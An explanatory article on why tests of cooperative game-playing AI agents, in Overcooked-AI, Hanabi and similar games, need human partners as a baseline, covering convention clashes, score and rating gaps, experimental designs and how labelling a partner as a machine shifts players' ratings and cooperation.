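# Human partners as a baseline for AI teammates in cooperative games

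## Why tests of cooperative agents need a human partner for comparison

In a cooperative game, the players win or lose together. In a fully cooperative game, the team has a single score, so nobody can gain at a teammate's expense. Computer scientists use these games to test how well a program works with people as a teammate. They put a person and a game-playing program (an "agent") on the same team, record the score, and ask the person afterwards what the partner was like. Most of the agents tested are learned agents, whose behaviour comes from training, rather than rule-based agents, which follow rules that people wrote.

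Most studies compare agents only with other agents. A smaller number also have a second person play in the agent's place, and the resulting score or rating is the human baseline. This baseline costs more to collect and isn't needed to tell which of two training methods is better, but researchers need it to judge whether the better method produces a decent teammate.

### Two games with a shared score

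Much of the research uses Overcooked-AI, a simplified version of a commercial video game. *On the Utility of Learning about Humans for Human-AI Coordination* (Carroll, Shah and colleagues, 2019) introduced it. Two cooks share a small grid kitchen. They put three onions in a pot, wait 20 time steps while the soup cooks, pour the soup into a dish and carry it to the serving counter. Each delivery earns the team 20 points. At every step, a player can move in one of four directions, stand still, or interact with whatever is in front of them.

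The cooking is easy, but coordinating with the other cook is hard, for different reasons in each of the five original kitchens. In Cramped Room, the players keep bumping into each other. Coordination Ring is a loop, so the players block each other unless both go round the same way. In Forced Coordination, neither player can make and serve a soup alone, so they have to pass items to each other. In Counter Circuit, players can save walking by passing onions across the central counter, but this is easy to miss. In Asymmetric Advantages, each cook is closer to a different part of the job.

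*The Hanabi Challenge* (Bard, Foerster and colleagues, 2019) proposed Hanabi, a card game for two to five players, as a test for AI. The deck has 50 cards in five colours, ranked 1 to 5. The team builds one stack per colour in rising order and scores a point per card, for a maximum of 25. Players see every hand except their own. On each turn, a player gives a hint, discards a card or plays one. A hint identifies all the cards of one colour or one rank in a teammate's hand and uses one of eight tokens. Discarding a card restores a token. The team loses a life for each wrong play and scores zero if it loses three.

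Bard and colleagues count at most 29 hints in a game of Hanabi, too few to identify both the colour and the rank of all 25 cards the team needs. Players therefore read extra meaning into a hint. If a teammate points out a single red card when nothing else about that card matters, the player can reasonably conclude that it is ready to play. A shared habit like this, which gives an action a meaning beyond what the rules give it, is called a convention. Playing Hanabi well depends on conventions, as does playing cooperative cooking games well, though to a lesser degree.

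### Why an agent can play well with itself and badly with people

The standard way to train a game agent is self-play, in which the program repeatedly plays with copies of itself and adjusts its behaviour to raise the score. If J(a, b) is the average team score when strategies a and b play together, self-play searches for the strategy π with the highest J(π, π), which does not depend on how well π plays with any other partner.

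Wrongly expecting a person to play optimally does little harm in a two-player competitive game, because the person's mistakes help the agent. In a cooperative game, a partner's mistakes lower the shared score. In a small example from Carroll and colleagues, the agent in the competitive version takes a cautious branch that guarantees it 3 points, and it gets 7 when the person blunders. In the cooperative version, the agent heads for a branch worth 8 points if its partner follows, but the partner goes the other way and the team gets 1.

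Agents can fail to coordinate even when neither makes a mistake. *A New Formalism, Method and Open Issues for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2021) describes robots that learn to avoid collisions by swerving. Swerving left works as well as swerving right if every robot does the same, so each training run settles on one side at random. When robots from separate runs meet, they follow different rules half the time and crash.

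*"Other-Play" for Zero-Shot Coordination* (Hu, Lerer and colleagues, 2020) illustrates the problem with a game in which two strangers each pull one of ten levers without talking. If both choose the same lever, they score 1 point for any of the first nine and 0.9 for the tenth. An agent trained through self-play learns to pull one of the 1-point levers and gets a perfect training score of 1, because its partner is a copy that always pulls the same lever. Which of the nine it learns is arbitrary, so two agents from separate training runs match only about one time in nine, for an average score of 0.11. The 0.9 lever is the only one a stranger could single out, but agents trained through self-play never pick it.

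Hu and colleagues' remedy, other-play, shuffles the labels during training. The agent maximises J(π, φ(π)), its score with a relabelled copy of itself, averaged over every relabelling φ that leaves the game unchanged. It therefore cannot rely on its partner to pick the same 1-point lever, so it learns to pull the 0.9 lever and earns 0.9 with both copies of itself and unfamiliar partners.

The same thing happens on a larger scale in full-sized games. In two-player Hanabi, one of Bard and colleagues' learned agents averaged 22.73 points out of 25 with copies of itself, but teams that mixed agents from separate training runs scored barely above zero. In two-player Overcooked-AI, Carroll and colleagues saw self-play agents that would move only clockwise, or only counterclockwise, around part of the Coordination Ring layout. Human players had no such preference, and the agents kept walking into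 them until the person gave way. *OvercookedV2* (2025), which presents a harder version of the game, describes agents that signal to each other by leaving an ingredient on the middle counter. With an unfamiliar partner, these agents may stall completely or repeatedly deliver the wrong recipe.

These agents fail at zero-shot coordination, which means playing well with a partner they never met in training, without practicing together. Under Hu and colleagues' strict definition, separate designers may agree on a training method but not on a strategy, and their agents then meet once. Nobody has trained human players by the agreed method, so an agent can pass a zero-shot test among agents and still be a poor partner for a person. In a preliminary test, Hu and colleagues found that people scored higher in Hanabi with an other-play agent than with a self-play one. Five years later, the *Ad-Hoc Human-AI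 Coordination Challenge* (2025) reported that other-play failed to produce successful human-AI coordination in the same game. Both findings can be right, because self-play agents play poorly with people, and an agent can do better than they do without coordinating well.

The more popular remedy is to vary the training partners. In fictitious co-play, a widely copied method, researchers run self-play several times from different random starting points and save a copy of each agent early, midway and late in training. The early copies represent unskilled partners. The researchers then freeze all the copies and train a new agent to score well with them by maximising the average of J(π, p) over the partners p. The pool is often small. In *Unifying Partner and Environment Diversity to Improve Human-AI Coordination*, Zhang, Liang and colleagues (2026) used six agents saved at three stages each,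 so eighteen simulated partners represent everyone the agent might meet.

*Learning to Cooperate with Humans using Generative Agents* (Liang, Chen and colleagues, 2024) argues that a list of separate partners cannot cover human strategies once a task becomes complex. Its agent, GAMMA, trains with partners that a generative model creates by blending known playing styles. Adding more partners does not close every gap in coverage. *Learning Zero-Shot Cooperation with Humans, Assuming Humans Are Biased* (2023) considers a two-player kitchen that offers both onions and tomatoes, where tomato soup takes many extra moves. Every simulated partner trained to maximize the score makes onion soup, so even a very large population leaves out the person who dislikes onions and reaches for tomatoes, and the agent spoils that person's soup. Work as recent as October 2026, such as *Grounded Joint-Attention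 Other-Play for Zero-Shot Coordination* (2026), still starts from the problem of clashing conventions.

### What a ranking of agents leaves out

Many training methods have the same aim, and researchers want to know which works best with real people. In the usual experiment, each person plays with several agents and compares them. Two studies from late 2026 did this with teams of one person and one agent.

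*Partially Observable Zero-shot coordination by Predicting Intention of Partner* (Yang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) reports a study that recruited 66 people in October to play Burrito-PO, a burrito-making game similar to Overcooked in which players see only a seven-by-seven window around their own cook. Each person played a two-minute game with each of three agents, in random order and without knowing which was which. The new agent, PIP, estimates where its unseen partner is and what the partner will do next. The other two were GAMMA and GOAT, a variant of GAMMA that seeks out generated partners the agent coordinates badly with.

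| | PIP | GAMMA | GOAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Players who ranked it first | 48 (72.7%) | 10 (15.2%) | 8 (12.1%) |
| Average score | 476.0 | 355.7 | 370.4 |
| Overall rating, from 1 to 7 | 5.27 | 3.45 | 3.18 |

The results convincingly rank PIP first among the three agents. The same people judged all three, and PIP's lead is large and statistically solid on score, preference and every survey category. The results are much weaker evidence of how good PIP is as a partner, because a first-choice share depends on the competition, and participants rated both rivals below 4, the midpoint of the scale. PIP would be about as welcome as a person if a human partner in the same seat would have earned 5.4, but well short if the human would have earned 6.5. Its 72.7% first-choice share would be the same in either case.

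Percentages do not help either, because they depend on how the scale is numbered. Yang and colleagues report that PIP's overall rating is 52.8% higher than GAMMA's on a scale from 1 to 7. If the scale had run from 0 to 6, the same answers would have given an improvement of 74%. The difference of 1.82 points is the same on both scales, but interpreting it still requires a reference point.

The November study, by Zhang and colleagues, is larger but also lacks a human partner for comparison. Its 73 players each played with agents built using six methods in one of two Overcooked-AI kitchens, Coordination Ring or Counter Circuit, for 200 time steps per game. The new method, CECP, trains agents across many kitchens as well as many partners. Its agents had the highest average score, and players found them more adaptable, less frustrating and less often in the way than the others. After each game,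 players rated seven statements, including one that the agent's actions were human-like. Readers can't tell what a real person would have scored on that statement, and there is no reason to assume it would be 5 out of 5.

Tests of cooperative agents normally don't include a human partner for comparison. In *Adaptively Coordinating with Novel Partners via Learned Latent Strategies* (2025), players answered questions about workload, trust and fluency (how smoothly a player feels the team's actions fit together) after games with three agents. In *CooT* (2025), players played with seven agents in each of three kitchens. Neither study included a human partner.

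Part of the reason is surely practical. A game between two people needs both online at once and takes twice as much participant time. Bard and colleagues wanted to compare their Hanabi agents with people but gave up, citing the difficulty of recruiting players, fatigue before enough data is collected, and bias from online players often abandoning a game once a perfect score is out of reach. People also pick up clues from a partner's eye movements or hesitation, which an agent does not give off in the same way. These obstacles make the comparison harder, but it is still necessary.

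### Three questions that a human baseline can answer

A human baseline lets researchers test whether an agent is as useful as a person, whether it is as pleasant and trusted, and how much it could still improve. The answers can differ, so it helps to consider each question separately.

The relevant measure of an agent's usefulness is the score gap, which is the team's score with a human partner minus its score with an agent in the same seat. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (Sarkar, Shih and Sadigh, 2023) shows how much a human baseline can add. In the study, 25 people played two-player Overcooked in Coordination Ring with four agents, which averaged 3.68, 2.48, 2.24 and 2.08. The best agent, CoMeDi, was far ahead of the others, but these scores alone don't show how any of the agents compares with a human partner. With an expert human partner, the average was 3.25. The other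 three agents were all clearly worse than the expert, by 0.77 to 1.17, so the differences among them matter much less than they seemed to without that comparison. CoMeDi outscored the expert by 0.43, which shows more than that it was better than the other agents, although the result is only just significant (p = 0.045) and comes from a small group.

CoMeDi was also one of the six methods in the November 2026 study, where CECP beat it. The two results together don't show that CECP is better than an expert human, because a human baseline applies only to the experiment that collected it. Zhang and colleagues trained their own CoMeDi agents, recruited different players and ran their own version of the test.

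The rating gap measures, separately from score, whether people like and trust an agent as much as a human partner. It is the mean rating of human partners minus the mean rating of the agent on the same questions. A team can score well even if the person dislikes the agent. The tomato-soup agent, for example, could keep filling orders and still infuriate the person whose plan it ruins. In the October 2026 data, teams with GOAT scored slightly more than teams with GAMMA, yet players rated GOAT lower in all six survey categories. This is only weak evidence of the same split, because the score difference is well within the noise.

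A team's score also doesn't show how the partners divided the work. *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium* (2026) reports two Overcooked experiments, one with pairs of people and one with a person and an agent. People who played with the agent gradually shifted towards delivering the dishes and left the onions to the agent, but the team's score did not change. Researchers would need a questionnaire to learn whether people enjoyed this division of labour, and a comparison with human partners to learn whether it is unusual.

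*Implicitly Aligning Humans and Autonomous Agents through Shared Task Abstractions* (2025) charts the highest score that two people reached in each Overcooked kitchen, which helps show how much room agents have to improve. The study's new agents clearly beat the older ones in three of the five kitchens. In the other two, Cramped Room and Coordination Ring, the older agents already scored close to the human best, so the gains there may be small because the kitchens are too easy to separate good agents from very good ones. This baseline is somewhat suspect, however, because the best score tends to rise as more pairs play and so depends on how many people the researchers recruited. A typical pair would score lower.

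### A reference point and not a ceiling

People can score higher with an agent than with another person, so the scores of human pairs should not be treated as an upper limit. In the first Overcooked-AI study, Carroll and colleagues tested three kinds of agent with 60 people in two-player games and added the scores of human pairs "for information". When paired with people, the agent trained with a human proxy, a model that imitates recorded human play, significantly outscored the human pairs in some kitchens. People move slowly, hesitate and get in each other's way, so an agent that does less of this can be a more productive partner.

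The highest score an agent could reach with a person is hard to determine. A better estimate is the score that the best possible partner could reach with that particular person, rather than the score that two well-matched agents reach together, which no team with a person on it can be expected to match. Carroll and colleagues approximated this limit in simulation by training an agent directly on the human proxy that they would later use to test it. This "gold standard" agent scored lower with the proxy than self-play agents do with each other, because the proxy's own limitations hold the team back. It still scored well above an agent that only imitated people and was paired with the same proxy. If real players are anything like the proxy, an agent that only matches the human baseline still has some room to improve.

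The human baseline also changes with practice. In the experiments in *CoGrid & the Multi-User Gymnasium*, pairs of people improved from one game to the next as they worked out a shared strategy. The scores of human-agent teams stayed roughly constant because the agent could do most of the work alone from the start. Comparing the two kinds of team on their first game would therefore give a different impression of the agent than comparing them on their last.

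### What changes with three or more players

All the human tests described so far had two players, and their results may not hold for larger groups. Even the ranking of agents can change with the number of players. Bard and colleagues tested Hanabi programs in teams of identical copies. With two players, one learned agent averaged 22.73 points and a rule-based program named WTFWThat averaged 19.45. With five players, the learned agent fell to 16.80 and WTFWThat rose to 24.89.

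A team of two contains one working relationship, a team of three contains three, and a team of five contains ten. In a mixed group of one agent and two people, one of the three relationships does not involve the agent. Sheng and Paleja (2026) tested such teams in a three-player kitchen game in *Beyond Partner Diversity*. They point out that the agent has to fit in with the coordination already forming between the people, and that a shared reward may not show which interaction produced a success.

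That second problem affects the human baseline directly. In a two-player game, replacing the human partner with an agent changes the only relationship. In a three-player game, an all-human team has three pairs of people who deal with each other, and replacing one person with an agent leaves one such pair. Some of the score gap between the two teams may come from the agent's play, and some from a change in how the two remaining people deal with each other. The gap can also look too small if two capable players work around a bad agent.

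Bard and colleagues noted that in Hanabi games with three to five players, a team might fail because the tested agent's teammates clash with each other, through no fault of the agent. They therefore filled all the other seats with copies of a single partner. People can't be copied, so the practical substitutes are to average over many different groups, or to have the same people play once with the agent and once with another person in its seat, in varying order.

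## Choosing the human comparison

Researchers who want a human baseline have to decide who the human partner will be and how that person will replace or join the agent. These choices determine what the resulting difference means. For scores, the quantity of interest is usually the score gap:

G = E[team result | person in seat] − E[team result | agent in seat]

E is the expected value, meaning the average over many games, and the other players are the same in both terms. If Ana and Ben are two of the players in a three-player game, G is their average score with a third person minus their average score with the agent. A positive G means they do better with the person.

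Holding the other players fixed means keeping the same people, even if they behave differently with the agent. If Ana stops passing onions as soon as the agent joins, the points the team loses count towards G because the agent's arrival caused the loss. G should exclude differences in talent, practice or kitchen layout. Only one partner can fill the seat in any one game, so researchers never observe both of the scores that G compares at once and have to estimate one of them from other games.

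### Four designs and what they estimate

| Design | Score gap | Rating gap |
|---|---|---|
| A person and an agent take the same seat in turn | Yes, if the order is random | Yes, from the same raters |
| A person and an agent play on the same team | No, because the team has one score | Yes, within a single game |
| A random draw fills each seat with a person or an agent | Yes, averaged over many kinds of team | Yes, with the same averaging |
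| Some teams are all human and others include a machine | Yes, if chance decides who joins which | Yes, but from different raters |

When a person and an agent take the same seat in turn, the remaining players are compared with themselves, so their skill level doesn't matter. But practice can distort the comparison. Suppose the remaining players score G points more with the person than with the agent, and L points more in their second game simply because they have played before. Groups that play with the person first will show a gap of G − L, and groups that play with the agent first will show a gap of G + L. If half the groups play in each order, L cancels out when the gaps are averaged.

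The practice effect does not cancel if people learn more from one kind of partner. If a game with a person raises the next score by L₁ and a game with an agent raises it by L₂, the average gap over both orders is G − (L₁ − L₂)/2, where G is the human partner's advantage without practice effects. The CoGrid experiments suggest that this could happen, since pairs of people improved from game to game while human-agent teams hardly did. If some of that learning carries over to the next partner, the design makes the agent look better than it is. Analysts can check by using only each group's first game, though this discards half the data.

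In a three-player game, three people and one agent can cover every combination in four games. All three people play together once, and each of the three possible pairs plays once with the agent. If the people score 60 together and the pairs score 50, 53 and 56 with the agent, the pairs average 53 and the gap is 7 points. In each game with the agent, the agent replaces one person from the all-human game and the other two players stay the same. The gap depends heavily on the single all-human score, so it would be sensible to play that game more than once.

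Putting a person and an agent on the same team requires at least three players, as in Sheng and Paleja's kitchen game with two people and one agent. One player can then rate both partners after the same game, so a lucky win or a bad mood affects both ratings. This is an efficient way to measure the rating gap, but it can't measure the score gap because both partners contribute to the same score. Each partner also affects the other's rating. A human partner may seem very skilled next to a clumsy agent, or unhelpful because the agent's mistakes keep them busy. The human's rating could therefore differ from what the same person would earn on an all-human team.

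Random mixing, which the organisers of a Capture the Flag tournament used, produces many kinds of team from one pool of players. If a coin toss decides whether a person or an agent fills each seat in a three-player game, then for any given seat, the other two players are both people in a quarter of games, one person and one agent in half, and both agents in the last quarter. A plain average over all games therefore mostly describes the effect of replacing a person with an agent on a team that already has at least one other agent. To find G for a team of two people and one agent, analysts need the quarter of games in which the other two players are people. They can use the remaining games to check whether adding a second agent hurts the team more than adding the first.

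The simplest design to run compares all-human teams with separate teams that include a machine. Each person plays on only one kind of team, but the two groups of people may differ. The observed difference in scores equals G + B, where G is the gap for the people on the all-human teams. B is the score those people would have achieved with the agent minus the score the people on the machine teams did achieve with it. Random assignment makes B zero on average. Without it, an all-human sample with better players will produce a positive observed difference even if the agent is exactly as good as a person.

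### Which person should take the seat

G also depends on which person the researchers choose as the human partner. Sarkar and colleagues used an expert, which sets a demanding standard and shows whether an agent could replace a practised partner. A partner from the same pool as the other participants is better for testing whether players would be worse off with the agent than with the partner they would ordinarily get. The number of human partners matters too. If one expert plays every game, researchers can estimate that expert's results more precisely by adding games, but they learn little about experts in general.

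For a test of zero-shot coordination, the fair comparison is a stranger. Two friends who often play Hanabi may already agree on what an odd hint means, which no agent could know on first meeting either of them. Klockmann and Flath (2025), who studied temporary teams in a competitive setting, note that earlier research identified familiarity and social skills as key factors in team performance. A friend is a reasonable choice for measuring how far the agent is from an established partnership, but some of the gap will then reflect how well the friends know each other. If the agent gets ten practice games with its partner, the stranger should get ten as well.

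Researchers also have to decide whether to match the partners in skill. Without matching, G measures how the score changes when this agent, with all its strengths and weaknesses, replaces a typical person. Matching makes the agent about as good as a person when each plays alone, so any remaining gap suggests a difference in teamwork. But matching also removes real advantages, such as speed, that users might want. It also requires a measure of skill that doesn't depend on the partner, which is impossible to get in a kitchen like Forced Coordination, where nobody can score alone.

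### A machine that missed as often as people do

In *Human Performance in Competitive and Collaborative Human–Machine Teams*, Bennett, Hedley and colleagues (2023) at the University of Newcastle in Australia tried skill matching in a two-player game resembling Pong. Players slid paddles sideways to stop balls from falling off the screen. The paddles could pass through each other, and the players couldn't talk. Each round lasted 45 seconds, with one, three, six or nine balls per player. In some rounds the players shared a score, in others they competed, and in others each could hit only balls of their own colour. Players also had to respond to signals at the edge of the screen.

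After exclusions, the data covered 63 pairs of people and 288 people who each played with a machine. The machine was either a learned agent, trained by rewarding it for hits, or one of two rule-based agents that calculated where and when balls would arrive. Bennett and colleagues tuned the agents to match the human pairs' miss rates instead of making them as good as possible. Those rates averaged about 5% with the fewest balls and 65% with the most.

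Human pairs missed a smaller share of balls than human-machine teams, by 5.2 percentage points on average. The two groups did not clearly differ with the fewest balls, but human-machine teams did worse at the three higher workloads. Human pairs also gained more from cooperating. Their miss rate was 5.3 points lower when they shared a score than when they competed, but only 0.6 points lower for human-machine teams.

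*The best team player*, the University of Newcastle's public summary of the study, reports that the researchers matched the machine's skill to the players' to assess teamwork fairly, and that human teams won. But the researchers matched the machines only to an average for human pairs, so a player could still get a machine that was weaker or stronger than they were. They also had to collect the human data first. Bennett and colleagues report no random assignment between the two kinds of team, and the mean age was 34.8 in the human pairs and 41.8 among the people who played with machines, a difference that could matter in a game of quick reactions. The 5.2-point figure also includes the rounds in which each player dealt only with their own balls, so it reflects more than a difference in teamwork.

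A second measure deals with part of this problem by comparing each team with its own members' solo results:

C = p(A) × p(B) − p(AB)

Here p(A) and p(B) are the shares of balls that the two players miss when they play separately, and p(AB) is the share they miss as a team. If one player misses 40% and the other 50%, and they play independently, both will miss the same ball 20% of the time. A team that actually misses 30% has a C of −0.10. Every kind of team in the study scored below zero, which is not very surprising because a player working separately could concentrate on half of the balls. But human pairs scored 0.055 higher than teams with a machine. This difference is better evidence of a teamwork problem than the raw miss rate, because slower players would have worse solo results too. The older sample may also have been slower to coordinate, though.

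The paddle positions help explain the difference. Two people who shared a score tended to split the screen between them. People paired with a machine did this less, so both paddles were more often in the same area. Hedley, Bennett and colleagues (2023), in *The Relationship Between Teaming Behaviours and Joint Capacity of Hybrid Human-Machine Teams*, analysed the same experiment and found that human pairs also moved less in step than human-machine pairs, except when there were few balls. Two paddles that chase the same ball leave others uncovered. One of the rule-based machines was programmed to stay away from the human's paddle during cooperative rounds, but its teams performed no better. Bennett and colleagues suggest that the machines could not take part in a shared plan and that people may have put less effort into cooperating with them, but the data don't show which matters more.

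### A strong player that made its team worse

The next experiment, from *Super Mario Meets AI* (Dell'Acqua, Kogut and Perkowski, 2025), studied teams playing Dash and Dine, a one-minute Nintendo Switch game in which players collect ingredients for recipes. The machine was the game's built-in computer player, which was clearly better than most people. It was not a learned agent, and nobody had trained it to cooperate with strangers, so the results are more informative about what happens when a capable machine joins a team than about agents designed to be good partners.

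Bruce Kogut described the experiment to Harvard Business Review in 2024. Participants first played four rounds alone so the researchers could measure individual skill. The researchers then formed 110 two-person teams and put pairs of teams in front of the same screen, calling the four players a "firm". Partners had to coordinate with each other and avoid bumping into the neighbouring pair. They played 12 rounds. After the sixth, the built-in player replaced one member of some teams, leaving a group of three people and one machine.

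In solo play, the machine collected 7.5 ingredients per round and people collected 6.4. Only 3% of the participants outperformed it. Yet in the first round after the change, teams with the machine gathered 8% fewer ingredients than teams that had kept their members. The loss halved over the next four rounds and disappeared in the sixth. Over all six rounds, the loss totaled about three ingredients per team.

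The whole team received a bonus for doing well, so players had a financial reason to welcome a stronger partner, but 84% of respondents preferred their human teammates. Surveys halfway through and at the end showed that teams became less sociable with the machine, and Kogut says that this reduced motivation, effort and trust. According to a summary from Columbia Business School, where Kogut teaches, people with a machine on their team were also worse at anticipating one another's movements and collided with teammates more often. Qin (2025) describes a long-standing belief among AI researchers that a good machine partner needs both human-like behaviour and superhuman intelligence. In Dash and Dine, superior skill alone did not help the average team.

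The losses were concentrated in low- and medium-skilled teams, and Kogut reports that the most skilled players' teams gathered slightly more after the machine joined. G is therefore an average over the players in the other seats. If the researchers had recruited only skilled gamers, they might have found a small advantage for the machine, so a report of a score gap should describe the other players as carefully as the agent.

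All-human teams in the same firm as a team with a machine also did worse. In the first round after the machine joined, they contributed as much to the firm's overall decline as the teams that had received it. A researcher who compared the two teams within a firm would therefore have found almost no gap. The human comparison has to come from games without the machine, because people who play alongside an agent are already affected by it.

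### Was it the machine or the change of partner?

Teams that received the machine lost a partner with whom they had played six rounds. The comparison teams lost nobody. The 8% loss therefore combines two things:

loss = (unchanged team − team with a new person) + (team with a new person − team with the machine)

The first bracket is the loss from any change of partner. The second is the score gap G, measured against a human newcomer. If a new person had caused a 5% loss, the machine would account for the other 3 points. If a new person had caused a 10% loss, the machine would have been a better new partner than the person.

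The researchers saw this problem before they collected the data. In July 2019, Perkowski, Dell'Acqua and Kogut (2019), in *Pre-Analysis Plan for "AI, Organizations, and Tacit Knowledge"*, proposed replacing one member of every four-person group with either a machine or another person. They predicted that the two would have different effects, both on the newcomer's partner and on the neighbouring pair. This plan would have estimated G directly, but it had no unchanged teams and so could not have shown the harm from disruption. In October, they revised it so that a third of the groups would get a machine, a third a new person (the "new hire" condition), and a third no change. The record in the AEA RCT Registry (2019), where economists register experiments in advance, lists a target of 240 people, or 20 four-person groups per condition.

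The new-hire groups in the study's design can separate the effect of disrupting a team from the effect of the newcomer being a machine. The researchers seem to have run these groups, since an early abstract of *Super Mario Meets AI* describes the random introduction of "automated players and new hires". Dell'Acqua's doctoral thesis, *Artificial Intelligence in Organizations* (2022), summarises its first chapter in similar terms. But neither summary includes a result for the new hires, and the abstract of the 2025 article mentions only automated co-workers. The 8% figure comes from the comparison with unchanged teams, so it cannot show on its own that a machine is a worse newcomer than a person.

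When the interviewer asked Kogut how he knew that the loss was not simply disruption, he said that the machine "uniquely extended this disruption" to neighbouring teams. He may be right, and the original plan included the comparison needed to test this, but he gave no figures for teams next to a new hire. A new person who didn't know the routine could presumably get in the neighbours' way too. In Dropbox's *What happens when AI joins your team?* (2025), Fabrizio Dell'Acqua put more weight on disruption, saying that a new human teammate also inevitably causes some. The quick recovery fits that account, but it also fits the possibility that people needed five rounds to get used to a machine in particular.

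The 84% preference has the same weakness. Respondents chose between people they already knew and a machine that joined halfway through, and some would surely have preferred their old partner to a new person too. To measure a rating gap, researchers would need ratings of the machine and of new human partners after the same number of rounds. They could also avoid the problem by forming new teams that each include the machine or a person in that role from the first round.

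### Why a human proxy is not enough

Recruiting new participants is expensive, whereas a human proxy, like the one Carroll and colleagues trained on recorded play, is always available and doesn't tire. A proxy can replace a person in a score comparison, with an error that depends on how well it imitates people, but it can't replace the person who rates the teammates. Recorded moves show where players tend to walk, but not whether they were annoyed when someone blocked their way. Researchers could train another model to predict questionnaire answers, but they would first have to collect such answers from people, and the predictions would be least reliable for a new agent that behaves unlike any those people had played with.

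The alternative is to have real people play with the proxy and rate it as though it were the human baseline. But a model can reproduce human averages without playing like any particular human. Suppose half of the recorded players go clockwise around the Coordination Ring kitchen and half go counterclockwise. A simple proxy that chooses each step in proportion to the recordings will keep changing direction, which none of the players did. Its overall mix of moves would match the recordings, but people would find it very frustrating to play with. If they gave it a low rating, a tested agent would seem closer to human than it is.

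The Newcastle machines were not proxies, because they were not trained to copy recorded moves, but they illustrate the risk. They missed about as many balls as people did, yet people shared the screen with them differently than with human partners. Proxies are useful for weeding out poor agents before participants arrive, but measuring how players feel about an agent compared with a person requires human partners as well as human players.

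## Deciding what players know about their partners

Players' ratings of a teammate depend on both how the teammate played and what the players believe it is. Suppose human partners earn a mean rating of 6.0 out of 7 and an agent earns 4.2. The agent may have earned the lower rating by blocking the cooking pot. Or it may have played exactly like a person and lost 1.8 points because players mark down any teammate they know to be a machine. The label effect is the change in ratings or behaviour caused by players' beliefs about what a teammate is. Developers can train an agent not to block the pot, but they can't use training to change the fact that the game labels it as an AI.

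Players can still know that their partner is an AI when they don't know which agent it is. In *Shaping Zero-Shot Coordination via State Blocking* (2026), players did not know which training method had produced their partner, but the screen marked the partner "AI" and the questionnaire called it "the AI partner". This is fair for ranking agents, because they all carry the same label, but it would be unfair if the comparison included a human partner.

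### Separating behaviour from belief

Researchers can separate the two causes with a two-by-two design. Either a person or an agent takes the seat, and the researchers tell the other players that it is a person or an agent, whether or not this is true. The mean ratings in this example are invented:

| | Label: person | Label: agent |
|---|---|---|
| A person plays | 6.0 | 5.4 |
| An agent plays | 5.2 | 4.2 |

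The behaviour effect is the person's advantage over the agent when both carry the same label. It is 6.0 − 5.2 = 0.8 under the label "person" and 5.4 − 4.2 = 1.2 under the label "agent", for an average of 1.0.

The label effect is how much a partner's score rises when the partner is called a person, comparing partners of the same kind. It is 6.0 − 5.4 = 0.6 when the partner is actually a person and 5.2 − 4.2 = 1.0 when it is actually an agent, for an average of 0.8.

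The interaction is the difference between the two label effects, 1.0 − 0.6 = 0.4, so the label "agent" lowers a real agent's score by 0.4 points more than it lowers a person's. This could happen if players excuse an odd move when they think a person made it but treat the same move as a defect when they think a machine did.

A study that always labels partners truthfully collects only the 6.0 and the 4.2. The gap of 1.8 equals the average behaviour effect plus the average label effect, but researchers can't tell from these two results how much each contributes. With equal numbers of separate teams in each cell, they need four times as many teams to estimate the interaction as precisely as either average effect.

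In a three-player game, researchers should assign labels to whole teams, because if two players are given different labels for the third, one may correct the other. A person labeled "agent" also has to go along with the label, which is much easier if nobody can chat.

### When to reveal the partner's identity

Most studies don't use false labels, so they have to choose when to tell players the truth.

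| When players find out | Can the label change play? | Can it change ratings? | Remaining bias |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never, or only after the questionnaire | No | No | Players' own guesses |
| Before play | Yes | Yes | The full label effect |
| After play, before the questionnaire | No | Yes | Players reinterpret what they remember |

Never telling players whether a partner is a human or an AI, as in the Capture the Flag tournament, comes closest to measuring the partner's behaviour alone. But players may still guess, and they may give a clumsy human partner a low rating partly because they think that partner is a machine.

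When players learn before the game that their partner is a machine, their ratings cover the whole experience of playing with a partner they know is a machine. The label can change how people play, and therefore how the partner responds, so it can affect ratings by changing the game itself as well as players' opinion of it.

If players learn whether their partner was a human or an AI only after play, the disclosure can't affect their scores. It can still affect their ratings if they fill in the questionnaire after being told. For example, they may decide that a pause they had taken for thought was a software fault. If the gap between human and AI partners is then larger in the ratings than in the scores, or smaller, the procedure may be the reason.

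Researchers could have players rate the partner before and after the disclosure. The change in ratings would estimate how much the label alters players' judgement of a game they have already played. It would probably underestimate the effect, since people like to appear consistent. The disclosure also has to wait until after the last game, because players who learn that one partner was a machine will suspect the next.

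### Label effects in two-player games

Ishowo-Oloko, Bonnefon and colleagues (2019) ran the classic experiment, reported in *Behavioural evidence for a transparency–efficiency tradeoff in human–machine cooperation*. They recruited 698 people to play at least 50 rounds of the prisoner's dilemma, in which two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. They do well if both cooperate, but each can gain by defecting while the other cooperates. Unlike Overcooked, the game is therefore not fully cooperative, and a player who distrusts the partner has a selfish reason to defect.

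The study used the full two-by-two design. Of the 350 participants who played with a person, 170 were told the truth and 180 were told that their partner was a bot. Of the 348 who played with a bot, 188 were told the truth and 160 were told that it was a person. The bot used a learning algorithm called S++, which rewards cooperation and punishes prolonged defection.

Participants cooperated in 46% of decisions with bots and 41% with people, so the bots' behaviour was slightly better at winning cooperation. But revealing that a partner was a bot reduced cooperation by about ten percentage points, more than cancelling this advantage. The label made no significant difference in the first round, but it did in the second and third, and cooperation with partners labelled as bots stayed lower through all 50 rounds. Telling another 190 participants that people do better if they treat the bot like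 a human did not help.

The label also changed how the bots played. S++ adjusts how large a payoff it expects. Participants defected more when they knew what it was, so its expectations fell further and it became less likely to try for mutual cooperation. An agent that adapts to its partner may therefore cooperate less when it is labeled "agent", in which case part of the label's effect on players comes from the agent's own moves.

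In *When Trust Collides*, Jiang, Yang and colleagues (2025) had 30 people play three sets of 50 rounds. The partner was always GPT-4 Turbo, but it was described as a person, a rule-based program or a language model. Participants cooperated 54.0% of the time with the supposed person, 47.5% with the supposed rule-based program and 47.7% with the language model. This supports the 2019 result, but the sample is small, and the 15 men accounted for most of the extra cooperation with the supposed person. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions* also found that, in all five of its experimental games, people made choices that reduced payoffs when they faced AI instead of a person.

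A much larger study found that a partner known to be a machine can win about as much cooperation as a human. Wang, Song and colleagues (2026), in *LLM agents overcome the machine penalty when acting fairly*, tested 1,152 students in China, who exchanged messages with a new partner before each of ten rounds of the prisoner's dilemma. Some knew whether their partners were human. Others knew only that they were playing with "intelligent machines or humans". In both settings, GPT-4 agents told to be fair, while slightly favouring themselves, did about as well as human partners. Agents told to be purely cooperative or selfish won less cooperation.

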